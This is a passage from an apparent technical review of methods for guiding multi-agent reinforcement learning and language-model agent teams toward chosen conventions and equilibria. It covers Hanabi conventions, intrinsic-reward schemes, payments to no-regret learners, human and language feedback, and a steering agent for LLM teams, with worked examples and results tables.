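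The 5 Save builds on this. Each colour has only one 5, so discarding it lowers the highest possible score by a point. In the example from the H-Group's *The 5 Save*, Bob has no marked cards and a 5 in slot 5, and Alice hints "5". Because the hint marks his chop, Bob knows to keep the card, even though he does not know its colour. The H-Group's *Save Clues* allows players to save only three kinds of card on the chop: 5s, 2s with no other visible copy, and cards whose other copies are all in the discard pile.

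The meaning of a hint depends partly on the position of the card. According to the H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, if a "5" hint marks a card one place away from the chop, it usually also means that the player should protect the card on the chop, unless the situation calls for a low-value hint to use up a turn. A team that often hints "5" may therefore not be using the 5 Save at all.

Liu and colleagues use both conventions as secondary goals for one guided agent. They describe the chop as the newest unhinted card, whereas under the H-Group's rule it is the oldest. Either rule could work for a team that shares it, but teammates who follow different rules can lose cards they need. For example, if Bob has just drawn a 5 into slot 1 and Alice expects him to discard his oldest card, she sees no need to hint. If Bob then discards his newest card, the 5 is lost.

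People also disagree about conventions. The online games site Board Game Arena asks players to respect the convention chosen by whoever set up the table, and has an option to display it. Its summary defines the chop as the oldest unmarked card, as the H-Group does.

### Why a high score does not identify the convention

Some of the best Hanabi programs use codes that few people would guess. HatBot, a hand-written program for five players, uses hints to send every teammate a recommendation at once. With four cards each, a player has eight possible recommendations, which are to play or discard one of the four. There are also eight kinds of hint, since the hinter can name a colour or a number to any of four teammates. HatBot works as follows:

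1. The hinter numbers the recommendations from 0 to 7 and adds up those for the four teammates. If they are 3, 5, 0 and 6, the total is 14.
2. The hinter divides the total by 8 and sends the remainder, 6, by choosing the matching kind of hint.
3. Each teammate sees the other three hands and works out their recommendations. The second teammate adds 3, 0 and 6 to get 9, and then finds the number that makes the remainder 6. That number is 5.

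WTFWThat, which uses a related code to convey information about the cards, averaged 24.89 points in five-player games, with a perfect score in 91.5 percent of them. FireFlower, a program with human-style conventions, averaged 21.78 in four-player games, compared with 24.83 for WTFWThat. In two-player games, FireFlower did better, averaging 22.56 to WTFWThat's 19.45. A team that only maximises its score may therefore have good reason to move away from human conventions, at least in games with more than two players.

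The cross-play results lead to the same conclusion. If two SAD agents each score about 24 with their own partners but fail together, they cannot both be following the convention that people use, and we can't tell from their self-play scores whether either is.

Action counts are more informative than scores, but they can also mislead. In Bard and colleagues' tables for one Rainbow agent, a "5" hint led the partner to play a card on the next turn about 85 percent of the time. Someone who counted only the "5" hints could mistake this for the 5 Save, in which the partner holds the card. Similarly, an agent might discard its oldest card only in response to a colour hint, without its teammates expecting it to discard that card next. A better test would pair the agent with a partner that already follows the convention and check whether each responds correctly to the other.

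## Guiding every agent through extra rewards or payments

An outside party can influence a team by changing what each agent earns. In Hanabi, for example, it could add half a point whenever a player carries out a 5 Save. Under global guidance, every agent *i* then learns from

rᵢ = r + λbᵢ,

where *r* is the task reward, bᵢ is the agent's bonus, and the weight λ sets how much the bonus counts. Researchers call such a bonus an intrinsic reward and the task's own reward extrinsic. They have designed most such bonuses to help a team earn more at its task, not to choose between equally good conventions.

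### Rewards for influencing other agents

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an agent a bonus for changing what other agents do. The algorithm computes the influence of agent *k* on agent *j* in four steps:

1. Agent *k* acts, and *j* works out the probabilities of its own next action, given what *k* did.
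2. The algorithm replaces *k*'s action with others that *k* might have taken and recalculates *j*'s probabilities for each.
3. It averages the results, weighting each action by how likely *k* was to take it. The average describes how *j* would behave if it took no notice of *k*.
4. The bonus is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities from steps 1 and 3. This measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero if they are identical.

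Summed over the other agents, the bonus is

cₖ = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ],

and agent *k* learns from αeₖ + βcₖ, where eₖ is its reward from the game. Suppose *j* turns right 90 percent of the time when *k* moves and 10 percent when *k* stands still, and *k* does each half the time. On average *j* turns right half the time, so the bonus for either action is about 0.37. If *j* ignores *k*, the bonus is 0 whatever *k* does. An influence bonus therefore gives an agent no reason to start signaling to a partner that ignores every signal. It can only strengthen a response that already exists.

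The tests used two games with five agents, each of which earned a point for every apple it collected. In Cleanup, agents must clean a river before apples will grow, but they cannot pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby. Because these agents had individual rewards, they were tempted to exploit one another, unlike a team with a shared reward. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training.

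| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (earlier method) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through visible actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence computed from a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

Every influence bonus worked better than no bonus, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. Inequity aversion penalises an agent when its reward differs too much from the others', so the agents must see one another's rewards. The influence methods don't require this. The results come from five training runs with the best settings found in a random search. In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues left out runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because the rest can score well more easily with one fewer harvester.

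In the version with visible actions, only some of the agents could be influencers. One influencer worked best in Cleanup, and three in Harvest. In one Cleanup run, the single influencer learned to move only when apples had appeared, so a teammate that could not see the apples could read its movements as a signal. This setup comes close to targeted intervention, although in the best Cleanup setting the influenced agents also received a bonus.

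Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can also be harmful, because one agent can change another's behaviour by getting in its way. They argue that messages are safer because the listener learns only from the game's reward and can ignore anything unhelpful. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were more often influenced by messages tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument, though a well-tuned run could produce both more influence and higher rewards without one causing the other.

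### Learning a separate bonus for each agent

A designer may not know which behaviour deserves a bonus. Du, Han and colleagues (2019), in *LIIR*, therefore have the training algorithm learn a bonus function for each agent. Training has an inner and an outer loop:

1. In the inner loop, each agent adjusts its policy to increase its own total of task reward and bonus. A separate "proxy critic" for each agent estimates that total.
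2. In the outer loop, the algorithm adjusts the bonus functions to increase the team's task return alone.

The outer loop uses the chain rule. Let η be the parameters of the bonus functions, θ′ the policies after an inner update, and *J* the task return. Then

∂J/∂η = (∂J/∂θ′)(∂θ′/∂η).

If a slightly larger bonus for passing would make a football agent pass more often, and more passing would raise the team's return, the bonus goes up.

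*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* had already used this approach for single agents, training the policy to maximise the sum of the task reward and the bonus, and the bonus parameters to maximise only the task reward. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, the conference that published LIIR, called the method a straightforward extension of that idea to cooperative teams. Du and colleagues tested LIIR against leading methods in StarCraft II battles and concluded that it was effective and gave individual agents informative rewards.

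The climbing game shows a weakness in LIIR's outer loop. Moving from (b, b) to (a, a) increases the team's reward only if both agents switch, but the gradient adds up the effects of each agent changing alone, and both effects are negative. LIIR would therefore tend to reduce the bonuses that could lead the team to (a, a). The outer objective also contains only the task return, so a guide with a secondary goal would have to add that goal to it.

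Later methods mostly changed how the algorithm produces or combines the rewards. *LIGS* (2021) generates bonuses that adapt to the task and to the agents' joint behaviour. *AIIR-MIX* (2023) replaces LIIR's weighted sum of team reward and bonus with a neural network that mixes them according to the situation. It reports better results than several leading methods in StarCraft II. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) brings human expertise into the learned rewards.

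### Rewards for effects on the environment

When a team earns a reward only for winning, some agents may learn to do nothing while others do the work. *Lazy Agents* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called LAIES to prevent this. It splits the state into an internal part and an external part, which in football might include the ball's position. An agent is fully lazy if its action has no causal effect on the next external state, and a team is fully lazy if its joint action has no such effect.

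LAIES trains a model to predict the next external state from the current state, the history and the joint action. To score one agent's action, the algorithm predicts the outcome of every other action the agent could have taken, keeping its teammates' actions the same. The individual diligence reward is the squared difference between the average of these predictions and the outcome predicted for the agent's real action. A collective diligence reward makes the same kind of comparison for the whole team's joint action, and the training bonus combines the two.

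For example, suppose an enemy has 10 units of health, an attack removes 2, and the agent's three other actions don't affect the enemy's health. Attacking scores (8 − 10)² = 4. Standing still scores (10 − 9.33)² = 0.44, because one of the alternatives is to attack. An action that raised the enemy's health by 2 would score at least as well as attacking, because squaring removes the sign of the difference.

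Liu, Pu and colleagues report that LAIES outperformed the leading earlier method in sparse-reward versions of StarCraft II and Google Research Football. They acknowledge that the designer must be able to separate internal from external states, and that an agent may be lazy in ways their definition does not cover. The definition could also count a useful agent as lazy, such as a defender who holds a useful position but hardly affects the ball.

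More recent work tries to direct such bonuses towards effects that matter. In *TMAE*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimate which parts of the state have a causal effect on a rare reward and have the agents explore those first. They report more efficient exploration than earlier methods on several benchmarks with sparse rewards. "Targeted" in the method's full name refers to parts of the state, not to a chosen agent.

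MAGIC, from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, addresses two problems with earlier influence rewards, which often missed delayed effects and could reward harmful ones. For example, an agent that steps aside may help a teammate only several moves later. To capture this, the algorithm goes through five steps for each agent:

1. It keeps the state and the teammates' current actions fixed, and replaces the agent's own action with 64 sampled alternatives.
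2. A learned model predicts how play would continue after the real action and after each alternative, usually for three steps. After the first step, all agents respond with their current policies.
3. The agent's score cᵢ is the average distance between its teammates' predicted states after the real action and after the alternatives.
4. The algorithm computes the team's advantage, A = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where *V* estimates future task return, *s* and *s′* are the states before and after the step, and γ discounts later rewards. *A* is positive if the step went better than expected.
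5. The bonus is λκcᵢ, where the "gate" κ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with *A*.

MAGIC won 86.0 percent of battles on average over six StarCraft maps and five training runs. The best earlier influence method, which looks only one step ahead, won 78.1 percent, and MAPPO with no bonus won 73.3 percent. Yu and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately on three of the maps.

| Version | Average win rate |
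|---|---|
| MAPPO with no bonus | 75.6% |
| One step ahead, with gate | 82.5% |
| Three steps ahead, no gate | 84.4% |
| Three steps ahead, with gate | 88.8% |
| Ten steps ahead, with gate | 68.2% |

Looking further ahead helps only while the predictions are good. At ten steps ahead, the model's predictions no longer distinguished actions with large effects from actions with small ones, and the team did worse than with no bonus.

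A weakness of the gate is that all agents share it, so an agent that obstructs a teammate can still earn a large bonus if the team's step goes well for some other reason. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the gate as a filter for the team and not a measure of each agent's contribution.

### When a bonus changes the equilibria

A bonus can make a team learn faster and still leave it in an outcome nobody wanted. The bonus can change the equilibria only if an agent can earn more of it by changing its policy.

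Potential-based shaping, which Devlin and Kudenko studied in multi-agent systems, is a bonus that no policy can increase in total. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays an agent for the change:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode of *L* steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᴸΦ(s_L) − Φ(s₀), because every potential in between is added once and subtracted once. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. No agent controls the starting state, so the bonus shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. This leaves what an agent gains or loses by deviating unchanged, so the Nash equilibria are exactly the same, even if each agent has its own potential function.

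For example, suppose two robots carry a shelf to a door 10 metres away, the potential is minus the distance left, and γ = 1. The robots get an extra reward of 1 for each metre forward and a penalty of 1 for each metre back. Their extra reward totals 10 whether they reach the door or stop 4 metres short, because in the second case the potential jumps from −4 to 0 when the episode ends. If the designer rewarded progress without penalizing retreat, the robots could walk back and forth and collect rewards for as long as the episode lasted.

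Shaping of this kind can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. By bringing rewards forward, it changes what they try early in training, which may lead them into a different basin of attraction. But it cannot remove a bad equilibrium. In a single-move game, for example, it adds the same amount to every action. The warehouse bonus, by contrast, is given only for choosing Space, and a bonus above 2 eliminates the equilibrium at (Speed, Speed).

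The influence bonus also depends on actions, and can make a good equilibrium unstable. Suppose company A in the warehouse game chooses first, and B sees the choice and makes its best reply, which is to copy it. A earns 9 from Space and 5 from Speed, so the task reward alone leads it always to choose Space. But an agent that always does the same thing has no influence by Jaques and colleagues' measure, since B's behaviour then never varies. If A chooses Space with probability *q*, its influence bonus is −ln *q* for Space and −ln(1 − *q*) for Speed, so the rarer action earns more. With α = 1, A is indifferent between the two when

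q = 1/(1 + e^(−4/β)).

A chooses Space 98 percent of the time at β = 1 but only 73 percent of the time at β = 4, and its average payoff falls from 9 to about 7.9. So a bonus for influence can undermine a simple convention such as "always choose Space", although it may help when agents need to signal something that changes.

### Paying learners to reach a chosen equilibrium

The bonuses so far reward general qualities such as influence or diligence. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) study a coordinator who can pay every player and wants them to reach a particular equilibrium. They ask how little the coordinator can spend to get them there.

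In their model, *n* players repeat a game for *T* rounds, with payoffs between 0 and 1. After each round, the coordinator sees what everyone did and makes payments, which cannot be negative. The coordinator knows the game but not how the players learn, and the model assumes only that they are no-regret learners. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned, payments included, if it had always played the best fixed strategy in hindsight. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Many standard algorithms for repeated games guarantee this, but deep reinforcement learning methods such as MAPPO generally do not.

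In a matrix game, the payment rule gives a small reward α to each player that chooses its target action. If any other player deviates from the target, a player that chose its target action also receives 1, the most it could have lost from the deviation. A player that chooses another action receives nothing.

In the warehouse, payoffs range from 3 to 9, so the compensation is 6 instead of 1. If the target is (Space, Space), A's payoffs become:

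| | B chooses Space | B chooses Speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Space** | 9 + α | 3 + 6 + α = 9 + α |
| **A chooses Speed** | 6 | 5 |

Space is now better for A whatever B does. Once both companies choose it, each payment falls to α. A compensation of 2 would have been enough here, but paying the full range works in every matrix game. In the penalty game with *k* = −100, the range is 110. If the target is (a, a) and the teammate plays c, choosing a yields −100 + 110 + α = 10 + α, slightly more than the 10 from c. The coordinator could equally well target (c, c) or even (b, b), which was not possible with the bonuses for better teamwork.

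A player gives up at least α each time it deviates, so a player with little regret cannot deviate often. A larger α reduces deviations but increases the payments once everyone complies. Zhang and colleagues balance the two by setting α = √ε, where ε = 4nR(T)/T and R(T) is an upper bound on each player's regret. They prove that the average payment to each player and the "directness gap" are then both at most 2√ε. The directness gap is twice the share of rounds in which the players miss the target.

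If R(T) = √T, two players miss the target in at most 9 percent of a million rounds, and each receives at most 0.18 per round on average. Halving these limits takes 16 times as many rounds. Total payments keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average payment per round tends to zero. These are worst-case limits, and Zhang and colleagues did not try to tighten the constants.

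They also prove that no fixed total budget is enough. In their counterexample, a game has a good and a bad equilibrium, and the players return to the bad one whenever the payments allow it. With a total budget of 10, the players can spend all but 120 rounds in the bad equilibrium and still qualify as no-regret learners. In the warehouse example, the outside party could stop paying once both companies had switched to Space because the argument there assumes learners that change their behaviour gradually and only for a gain, and such learners will stay at (9, 9). Low regret alone does not rule out a coordinated return to Speed.

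Steering is harder in games with several moves. Payments with a fixed upper limit still work if the coordinator can see each player's whole strategy, including what the player would have done in situations that never arose. If the coordinator sees only the moves players made, no fixed limit works for every game.

Zhang and colleagues show this with a game in which each of *n* players chooses Stag or Hare. In most rounds, one randomly chosen player acts alone and gets 1/2 for Hare or nothing for Stag. In the other rounds, which occur with probability 1/(n + 1), all the players choose in turn, starting with a random player. If all choose Stag, each gets 1, but the first Hare ends the round and everyone gets nothing. Everyone choosing Stag is the best equilibrium, but everyone choosing Hare is also an equilibrium.

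Suppose everyone is playing Hare. The coordinator could pay a player for choosing Stag when that player acts alone, but it would have to keep paying after everyone had switched. To pay only while others are still choosing Hare, the coordinator must wait for a round in which all players are asked and this player goes first. Such rounds are *n* times rarer than rounds in which the player acts alone, so the payment must exceed *n*/2 to make up for the lost Hare payoffs. With ten players, the payment must be more than five times the highest payoff in the game.

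Steering is still possible if the limit on payments can grow with *T*, but it is slower. Ignoring constants that depend on the game, the average payment and the directness gap shrink as T^(−1/8) instead of T^(−1/4). After 100 million rounds, these factors are 0.1 and 0.01, respectively. Hanabi belongs to the harder case unless the coordinator can inspect the agents' policies. A coordinator that only watches a game can see whether a player kept the card that a "5" hint marked, but not what the player would have done with a different hand.

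### The cost of guiding everyone

All these methods need a lot of information. Jaques and colleagues' basic version needs access to the other agents' policies during training. The version with a learned model doesn't, but it gives a bonus only for influencing agents in view, because predictions about the others are less accurate. MAGIC needs the full state and a reliable model of the environment. Zhang and colleagues' coordinator needs to know the payoffs, observe every player and have a way to pay each of them.

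Steering a larger team also takes more rounds of play or more computation. In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, ε is proportional to *n*, so if regret grows as √T, ten players need 25 times as many rounds as two for the same guarantee. In MAGIC, evaluating each agent's alternatives requires predicting how all the agents would respond. With 64 alternatives and three steps, this takes about 3,250 policy evaluations per sampled moment for five agents and 13,000 for ten. Even so, MAGIC was the strongest method Yu and colleagues compared in a pursuit task with ten agents.

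Bonuses for different agents can also conflict. Jaques and colleagues trained agents to value the others' rewards as well as their own, which raised the group's total. But in every Cleanup solution with a total above 20, at least one agent received a reward of zero or less. This is not a problem for a team with a shared reward, but it probably would be for agents with separate owners.

Many of these burdens are small in a simulation, because the designer already has access to every agent, and LIIR and MAGIC need their bonuses only during training. Liu, Wang and colleagues' argument that guiding everyone is impractical therefore applies more strongly when the agents belong to different parties, or when a person has to judge each agent's behaviour.

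Some earlier work guided only part of a group. Jaques and colleagues cite Peysakhovich and Lerer's finding that training even one agent to value the others' rewards can help the group significantly. Zhang and colleagues describe a protocol by Balcan and others that advises only some of the players. It assumes that the advised players at first obey even against their own interest and that the rest play best responses. These assumptions are stronger than those Zhang and colleagues make, and the protocol guarantees only an approximately optimal outcome.

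## Guiding a whole team with human or language feedback

A designer who gives agents a bonus reward has to write the desired behaviour as a formula. Many people find it easier to watch a team and say what went wrong, or which of two attempts was better. Both kinds of feedback can guide a whole team, but someone has to spend time watching and judging the team.

### Turning comments into rewards

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *M3HF*, let people comment in plain language on a team while it is still learning. Their method pauses training at fixed intervals, at most five times in all. In their version of the cooking game Overcooked, the agents play 5,000 episodes between pauses. Each pause has four steps:

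1. The agents play some episodes with their current policies. A person watches the video and comments on it.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, splits the comment into instructions for particular agents and instructions for the whole team.
3. For each agent, the language model picks a reward template and fills in the details. There are templates for the distance between two objects, for taking a particular action, and for getting an object into a particular state.
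4. The algorithm adds the new reward to the agent's pool, which at first contains only the task reward, and recalculates the weights. The agent then trains on the weighted sum.

For example, if the person says the red chef should fetch the onion, the red chef's new reward is the negative of its distance from the onion. The agents learn with IPPO and have separate policies, so this comment directly changes only the red chef's training. Addressing every comment to the red chef would be a form of targeted intervention.

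The weights matter because a reward like this can distort the task. The chef loses points at every step it spends away from the onion, so the reward is not potential-based shaping. If the distance is in grid cells, a chef that stays three cells away for a 200-step episode loses 600 points before weighting, while a correct salad earns 200.

A new reward enters the pool with a weight of one divided by the number of rewards in the pool. The algorithm multiplies each older weight by a power of a decay factor α, with a higher power for older rewards, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With α = 0.9, the first comment gets 36 percent of the weight and the task reward keeps 64 percent. As written, the algorithm decays the task reward's weight the most, because that reward is the oldest in the pool. Its share would drop to 21 percent after four comments if nothing else changed the weights.

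To discount poor feedback, the algorithm compares the task return before and after the newest reward took effect. If the return rose, the algorithm raises that reward's weight by a small amount. Otherwise, it lowers the weight by the same amount, but never below zero.

This test works against a secondary goal, such as switching to a convention that earns exactly as much as the current one. If a person asks the team to switch, the task return doesn't rise, so the algorithm treats the request as poor feedback and lowers its weight. M3HF is therefore better suited to helping a team do its task than to choosing between equally good equilibria.

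Wang and colleagues also prove that the benefits of useful comments accumulate, while poor comments can cause only a single loss of limited size. The proof assumes that training always finds a nearly optimal policy for the current rewards, but independent learners in the climbing game often fail to find one. The limit on the loss is also loose because it contains the factor 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 at the experiments' discount factor of 0.99.

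### Results in Overcooked and football

The Overcooked team has three chefs in a seven-by-seven kitchen, and each chef sees only the area around it. They must chop vegetables, combine them on a plate and deliver the salad. The tests covered three kitchen layouts and two recipes, with three training runs each. In all six combinations of layout and recipe, M3HF did better than MAPPO, IPPO without feedback, and an earlier method for multi-step actions. People gave the feedback, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many took part or how experienced they were.

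They also removed parts of the method in the kitchen with a dividing wall, using the three-vegetable recipe.

| Feedback | Average return |
|---|---|
| Comments only at the start of training | 43.1 |
| Comments turned into rewards without parsing | 45.3 |
| Parsed comments, no weight adjustment | 68.7 |
| Full M3HF | 102.7 |

The low score for early comments makes sense, because a person can't correct mistakes the team hasn't made yet.

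The size of the comments' advantage over a hand-written bonus is less certain. In a second comparison on the same task, M3HF scored 164.8 after only 400 training iterations, and the paper does not explain why this differs from the earlier score of 102.7. After 1,000 iterations, IPPO scored 27.4. IRAT, a method that adds hand-designed individual rewards, scored 94.9 with a simple bonus for picking up or chopping any ingredient. If 102.7 is the more reliable figure, people's comments were only slightly better than that bonus. Two bonuses with more elaborate designs scored only about 34, so a designer without feedback could easily have chosen one of the worse bonuses.

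Wang and colleagues simulated the low-quality feedback. In their example, the comment wrongly said the agents had completed the task and had nothing to improve. The team performed slightly worse than plain IPPO. This is a mild test, since empty praise gives the language model no wrong behaviour to reward and is therefore easier to discount than a confident instruction to do the wrong thing.

They also replaced the person with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model that can watch video. It gave vague advice, such as "improve coordination", which helped the team little. A current model might do better.

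In a football simulation with five players on each side, M3HF won more often than the baselines and beat them on most other measures. The person typically watched the first minute of play and then commented, for example, that players should run into space.

### What comparisons must cover

Instead of commenting, a person can compare two recorded episodes and say which is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study how to find a Nash equilibrium from a fixed set of such comparisons. They assume that a player whose total reward is r(τ) in episode τ and r(τ′) in episode τ′ prefers the first with probability

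P(τ preferred to τ′) = e^r(τ) / (e^r(τ) + e^r(τ′)).

If two episodes have total rewards of 3 and 2, the player prefers the one with the higher total 73 percent of the time. The learner looks for the rewards that best explain the player's choices, then for an equilibrium under those rewards.

Data that cover the best policy are enough for a single agent, because it can avoid actions it has no data on, but with several agents, data on the equilibrium alone are not enough. Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove this with two games in which the row player wants a high number and the column player a low one.

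| | Game 1: left | Game 1: right | Game 2: left | Game 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium is (top, left) in the first game and (bottom, right) in the second. Both outcomes are worth 0.5 in both games, so if the data contain only these two outcomes, no number of comparisons between them can show which game the players are in.

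The Nash gap measures the resulting error by adding up what each player could gain by changing its own policy alone. It is zero at an equilibrium. If the row player chooses top with probability *p* and the column player chooses left with probability *q*, the gap is 1 − (p + q)/2 in the first game and (p + q)/2 in the second. The two gaps add up to 1, so every joint policy has a gap of at least 0.5 in one of the games. A single reliable observation of (top, right) would distinguish the games, because it is worth 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

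A learner therefore needs data on the equilibrium and on what happens when any one agent deviates from it, a condition called unilateral coverage. These are exactly the comparisons in the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that unilateral coverage is sufficient, using an algorithm that works as follows:

1. For a candidate joint policy, it takes a cautious, low estimate of what each agent earns now.
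2. It takes a high estimate of what each agent could earn by deviating alone.
3. It adds up the differences and chooses the joint policy with the smallest total.

Good data on one-agent deviations makes the two estimates accurate around the equilibrium, so the total there is small. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) likewise describes unilateral coverage as necessary and sufficient for a meaningful guarantee in general. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) shows that data on only the deviation that looks best under an optimistic estimate is sometimes enough.

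In the climbing game, this coverage can consist of data on (b, b), worth 7, and its four one-agent deviations, worth −30, −30, 0 and 6. These data are enough to show that (b, b) is an equilibrium, but they contain no information about (a, a), worth 11, because both agents have to change their actions to reach it. A guide who wants a particular equilibrium has to make sure the data include it.

The two-game proof also applies to opponents rather than teammates. A team's best joint policy is always an equilibrium, so a central learner that treats the team as one agent should be able to learn it without data on every deviation, provided the data include cases where that policy beats alternatives.

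In experiments, varied data also helped cooperative teams. Zhang, Wang and colleagues mixed episodes from fully trained "experts", partly trained "rookies", agents that acted at random, and teams of experts with one rookie. They simulated all the preferences from the true returns. The table shows results for a method that combines VDN with a penalty for actions that are rare in the data. In Spread, agents try to cover landmarks without colliding. In Reference, each of two agents knows only the other's destination.

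| Share of the episodes | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All expert | −21.01 | −28.97 | 3.36 |
| 75% expert, 25% random | −20.98 | −18.80 | 35.26 |
| 50% expert, 25% one rookie among experts, 25% random | −21.03 | −18.80 | 221.80 |
| 25% of each kind | −21.16 | −18.89 | 238.89 |

Training on expert data alone fails partly because comparisons between good episodes contain little information about what makes an episode bad, which is a simpler explanation than missing deviations. The second and third rows are a better test of the theory because both include the same share of random play. In Overcooked, switching a quarter of the data from expert teams to teams with one rookie raised the return from 35 to 222. This fits the theory, though the rookies also added medium-quality play. In Spread, the mix made no difference, and in a fourth task, a chase that demands precise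 movement, expert data mattered more than variety.

### A supervisor for language-model agents

A supervisor can also guide a team by sending it messages while it works, without changing the agents' rewards. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this on a team of five language-model agents that search for answers to questions. The agents have different roles and work in a fixed order. A separate steering agent reads the goal and each message passed between agents, and can let the message through, add a note, or reject it and ask for another attempt.

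It should catch problems such as a verifier that checks thoroughly but keeps rejecting correct answers, so the team wastes effort on revisions.

No person gives feedback here. The steering agent learns from the scores of finished tasks:

1. The algorithm takes a moment from the middle of an earlier run.
2. The steering agent tries several interventions at that moment, and the team finishes the task after each one. The team also finishes it without any intervention.
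3. Interventions that led to above-average scores become more likely. The average includes the runs without intervention.
4. A quick yes-or-no check learns to rank moments by how much intervening changed the score, for better or worse. This check decides when the steering agent should stop to reason about an intervention.

The table gives the average over seven question-answering benchmarks. The F1 score measures, from 0 to 100, how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

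| Steering | Average F1 | Change | Interventions per task | Agent turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.49 | | | 9.2 |
| Untrained, at about 25% of turns | 41.44 | −1.04 | 3.37 | 13.5 |
| Trained, at about 25% of turns | 46.39 | +3.90 | 2.67 | 10.4 |
| Untrained, at every handoff | 35.34 | −7.14 | 10.19 | 24.1 |
| Trained, at every handoff | 47.83 | +5.34 | 6.00 | 11.9 |

More guidance made the team worse when the guide was untrained. When the untrained agent steered at every handoff, it more than doubled the number of turns, probably because it kept sending work back. The trained agent improved the score overall but added 2.7 turns per task. Compared with no steering, it raised the score by 18.1 and 16.3 points on two benchmarks that require combining several facts, but lowered it by 3.5 and 2.8 points on two with simpler questions.

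Shen and colleagues train only the steering agent. Unlike agents in MARL, the five agents it supervises never learn, so they retain no new behavior once it is removed. They also follow a note because it is part of their input, whereas a reinforcement learner follows a teammate's lead because that raises its reward. An advantage is that the same steering agent can supervise other models. In tests with a single search agent, a steering agent trained alongside a Qwen model raised the scores of three models it had not trained with by 5.9 to 15.8 points.

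### Telling every agent part of the algorithm

Another option is to give agents instructions before they start. Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, varied how much of a known algorithm they described to 16 language-model agents. The agents sit in a network and exchange messages only with their neighbours. They have to solve three kinds of problem:

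- **Colouring:** each agent chooses a colour that differs from its neighbours' colours.
- **Matching:** neighbours pair up.
- **Vertex cover:** the agents choose a group of members so that every link has at least one of them at an end.

Many of these problems have several equally good solutions. In colouring, for example, swapping red and blue throughout a solution gives another solution, so the agents must agree on one, as in the penalty game. One of the algorithms uses a convention for this: agents with higher priority choose first.

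At the lowest level of guidance, the agents received only the task. At higher levels they received plain-language descriptions of the algorithm's supporting functions, pseudocode for those functions, pseudocode for the main procedure, or the full pseudocode. All 16 agents received the same text at each level. The table shows errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash over 15 networks, as the average of ln(1 + squared error), so lower is better. The first three columns use the priority rule and easier versions of the problems. The last column uses an algorithm that tries choices in order and undoes those that conflict, and its problem requires the smallest possible cover.

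| Guidance | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover | Smallest vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 1.03 | 2.74 | 2.90 |
| Function descriptions | 0.55 | 0.78 | 2.21 | 4.23 |
| Function pseudocode | 0.34 | 0.80 | 3.03 | 2.77 |
| Main pseudocode | 1.05 | 1.85 | 2.34 | 3.97 |
| Full pseudocode | 0.76 | 2.61 | 3.48 | 1.54 |

Rachmut and colleagues conclude that partial pseudocode consistently beats no guidance, but their figures are more mixed. Every kind of guidance helped with colouring, but pseudocode for the main procedure made matching worse, and the full pseudocode worked best for finding the smallest vertex cover. Guidance generally helped Llama 3.1 8B but made little difference to Qwen 2.5 7B. The three models tested are now old, and newer ones may follow long instructions more reliably.

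This study involves no learning, so it can't show whether agents would adapt to a teammate that had received the instructions. Rachmut and colleagues leave to future work the study of teams in which some agents get more guidance than others.

### How human effort grows with the team

None of these studies measured how the time people spend giving feedback changes as the number of agents increases, but their figures suggest that this time depends heavily on the kind of feedback.

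Written instructions take the least human effort. Rachmut and colleagues' text takes no longer to write for 160 agents than for 16, although it may not work as well in the larger team. Comments also take little effort at the team sizes tested. M3HF needed at most five rounds of them for three chefs, and in football, five one-minute clips would take only five minutes to watch. However, the person commenting has to follow every agent closely enough to notice which one is making the mistake. This is manageable with five football players on one screen, but it would not be with fifty delivery robots in different streets.

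Comparisons take far more human time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used ten pairs for every recorded episode, or 9,600 pairs in Overcooked and 384,000 in each of the simpler tasks. At ten seconds per pair, a person would need about 27 hours for Overcooked and 1,070 hours for each simpler task. In their general setting, each pair also needs a separate preference for every agent, though one preference would be enough for a team with a shared reward.

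Larger teams make this worse. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues added agents to Spread and kept the default settings, the advantage over random play disappeared.

| Agents | Trained return per agent | Random return per agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −31.13 | −50.83 | 19.70 |
| 5 | −28.26 | −36.92 | 8.66 |
| 6 | −26.92 | −28.56 | 1.64 |
| 7 | −25.48 | −23.62 | −1.86 |

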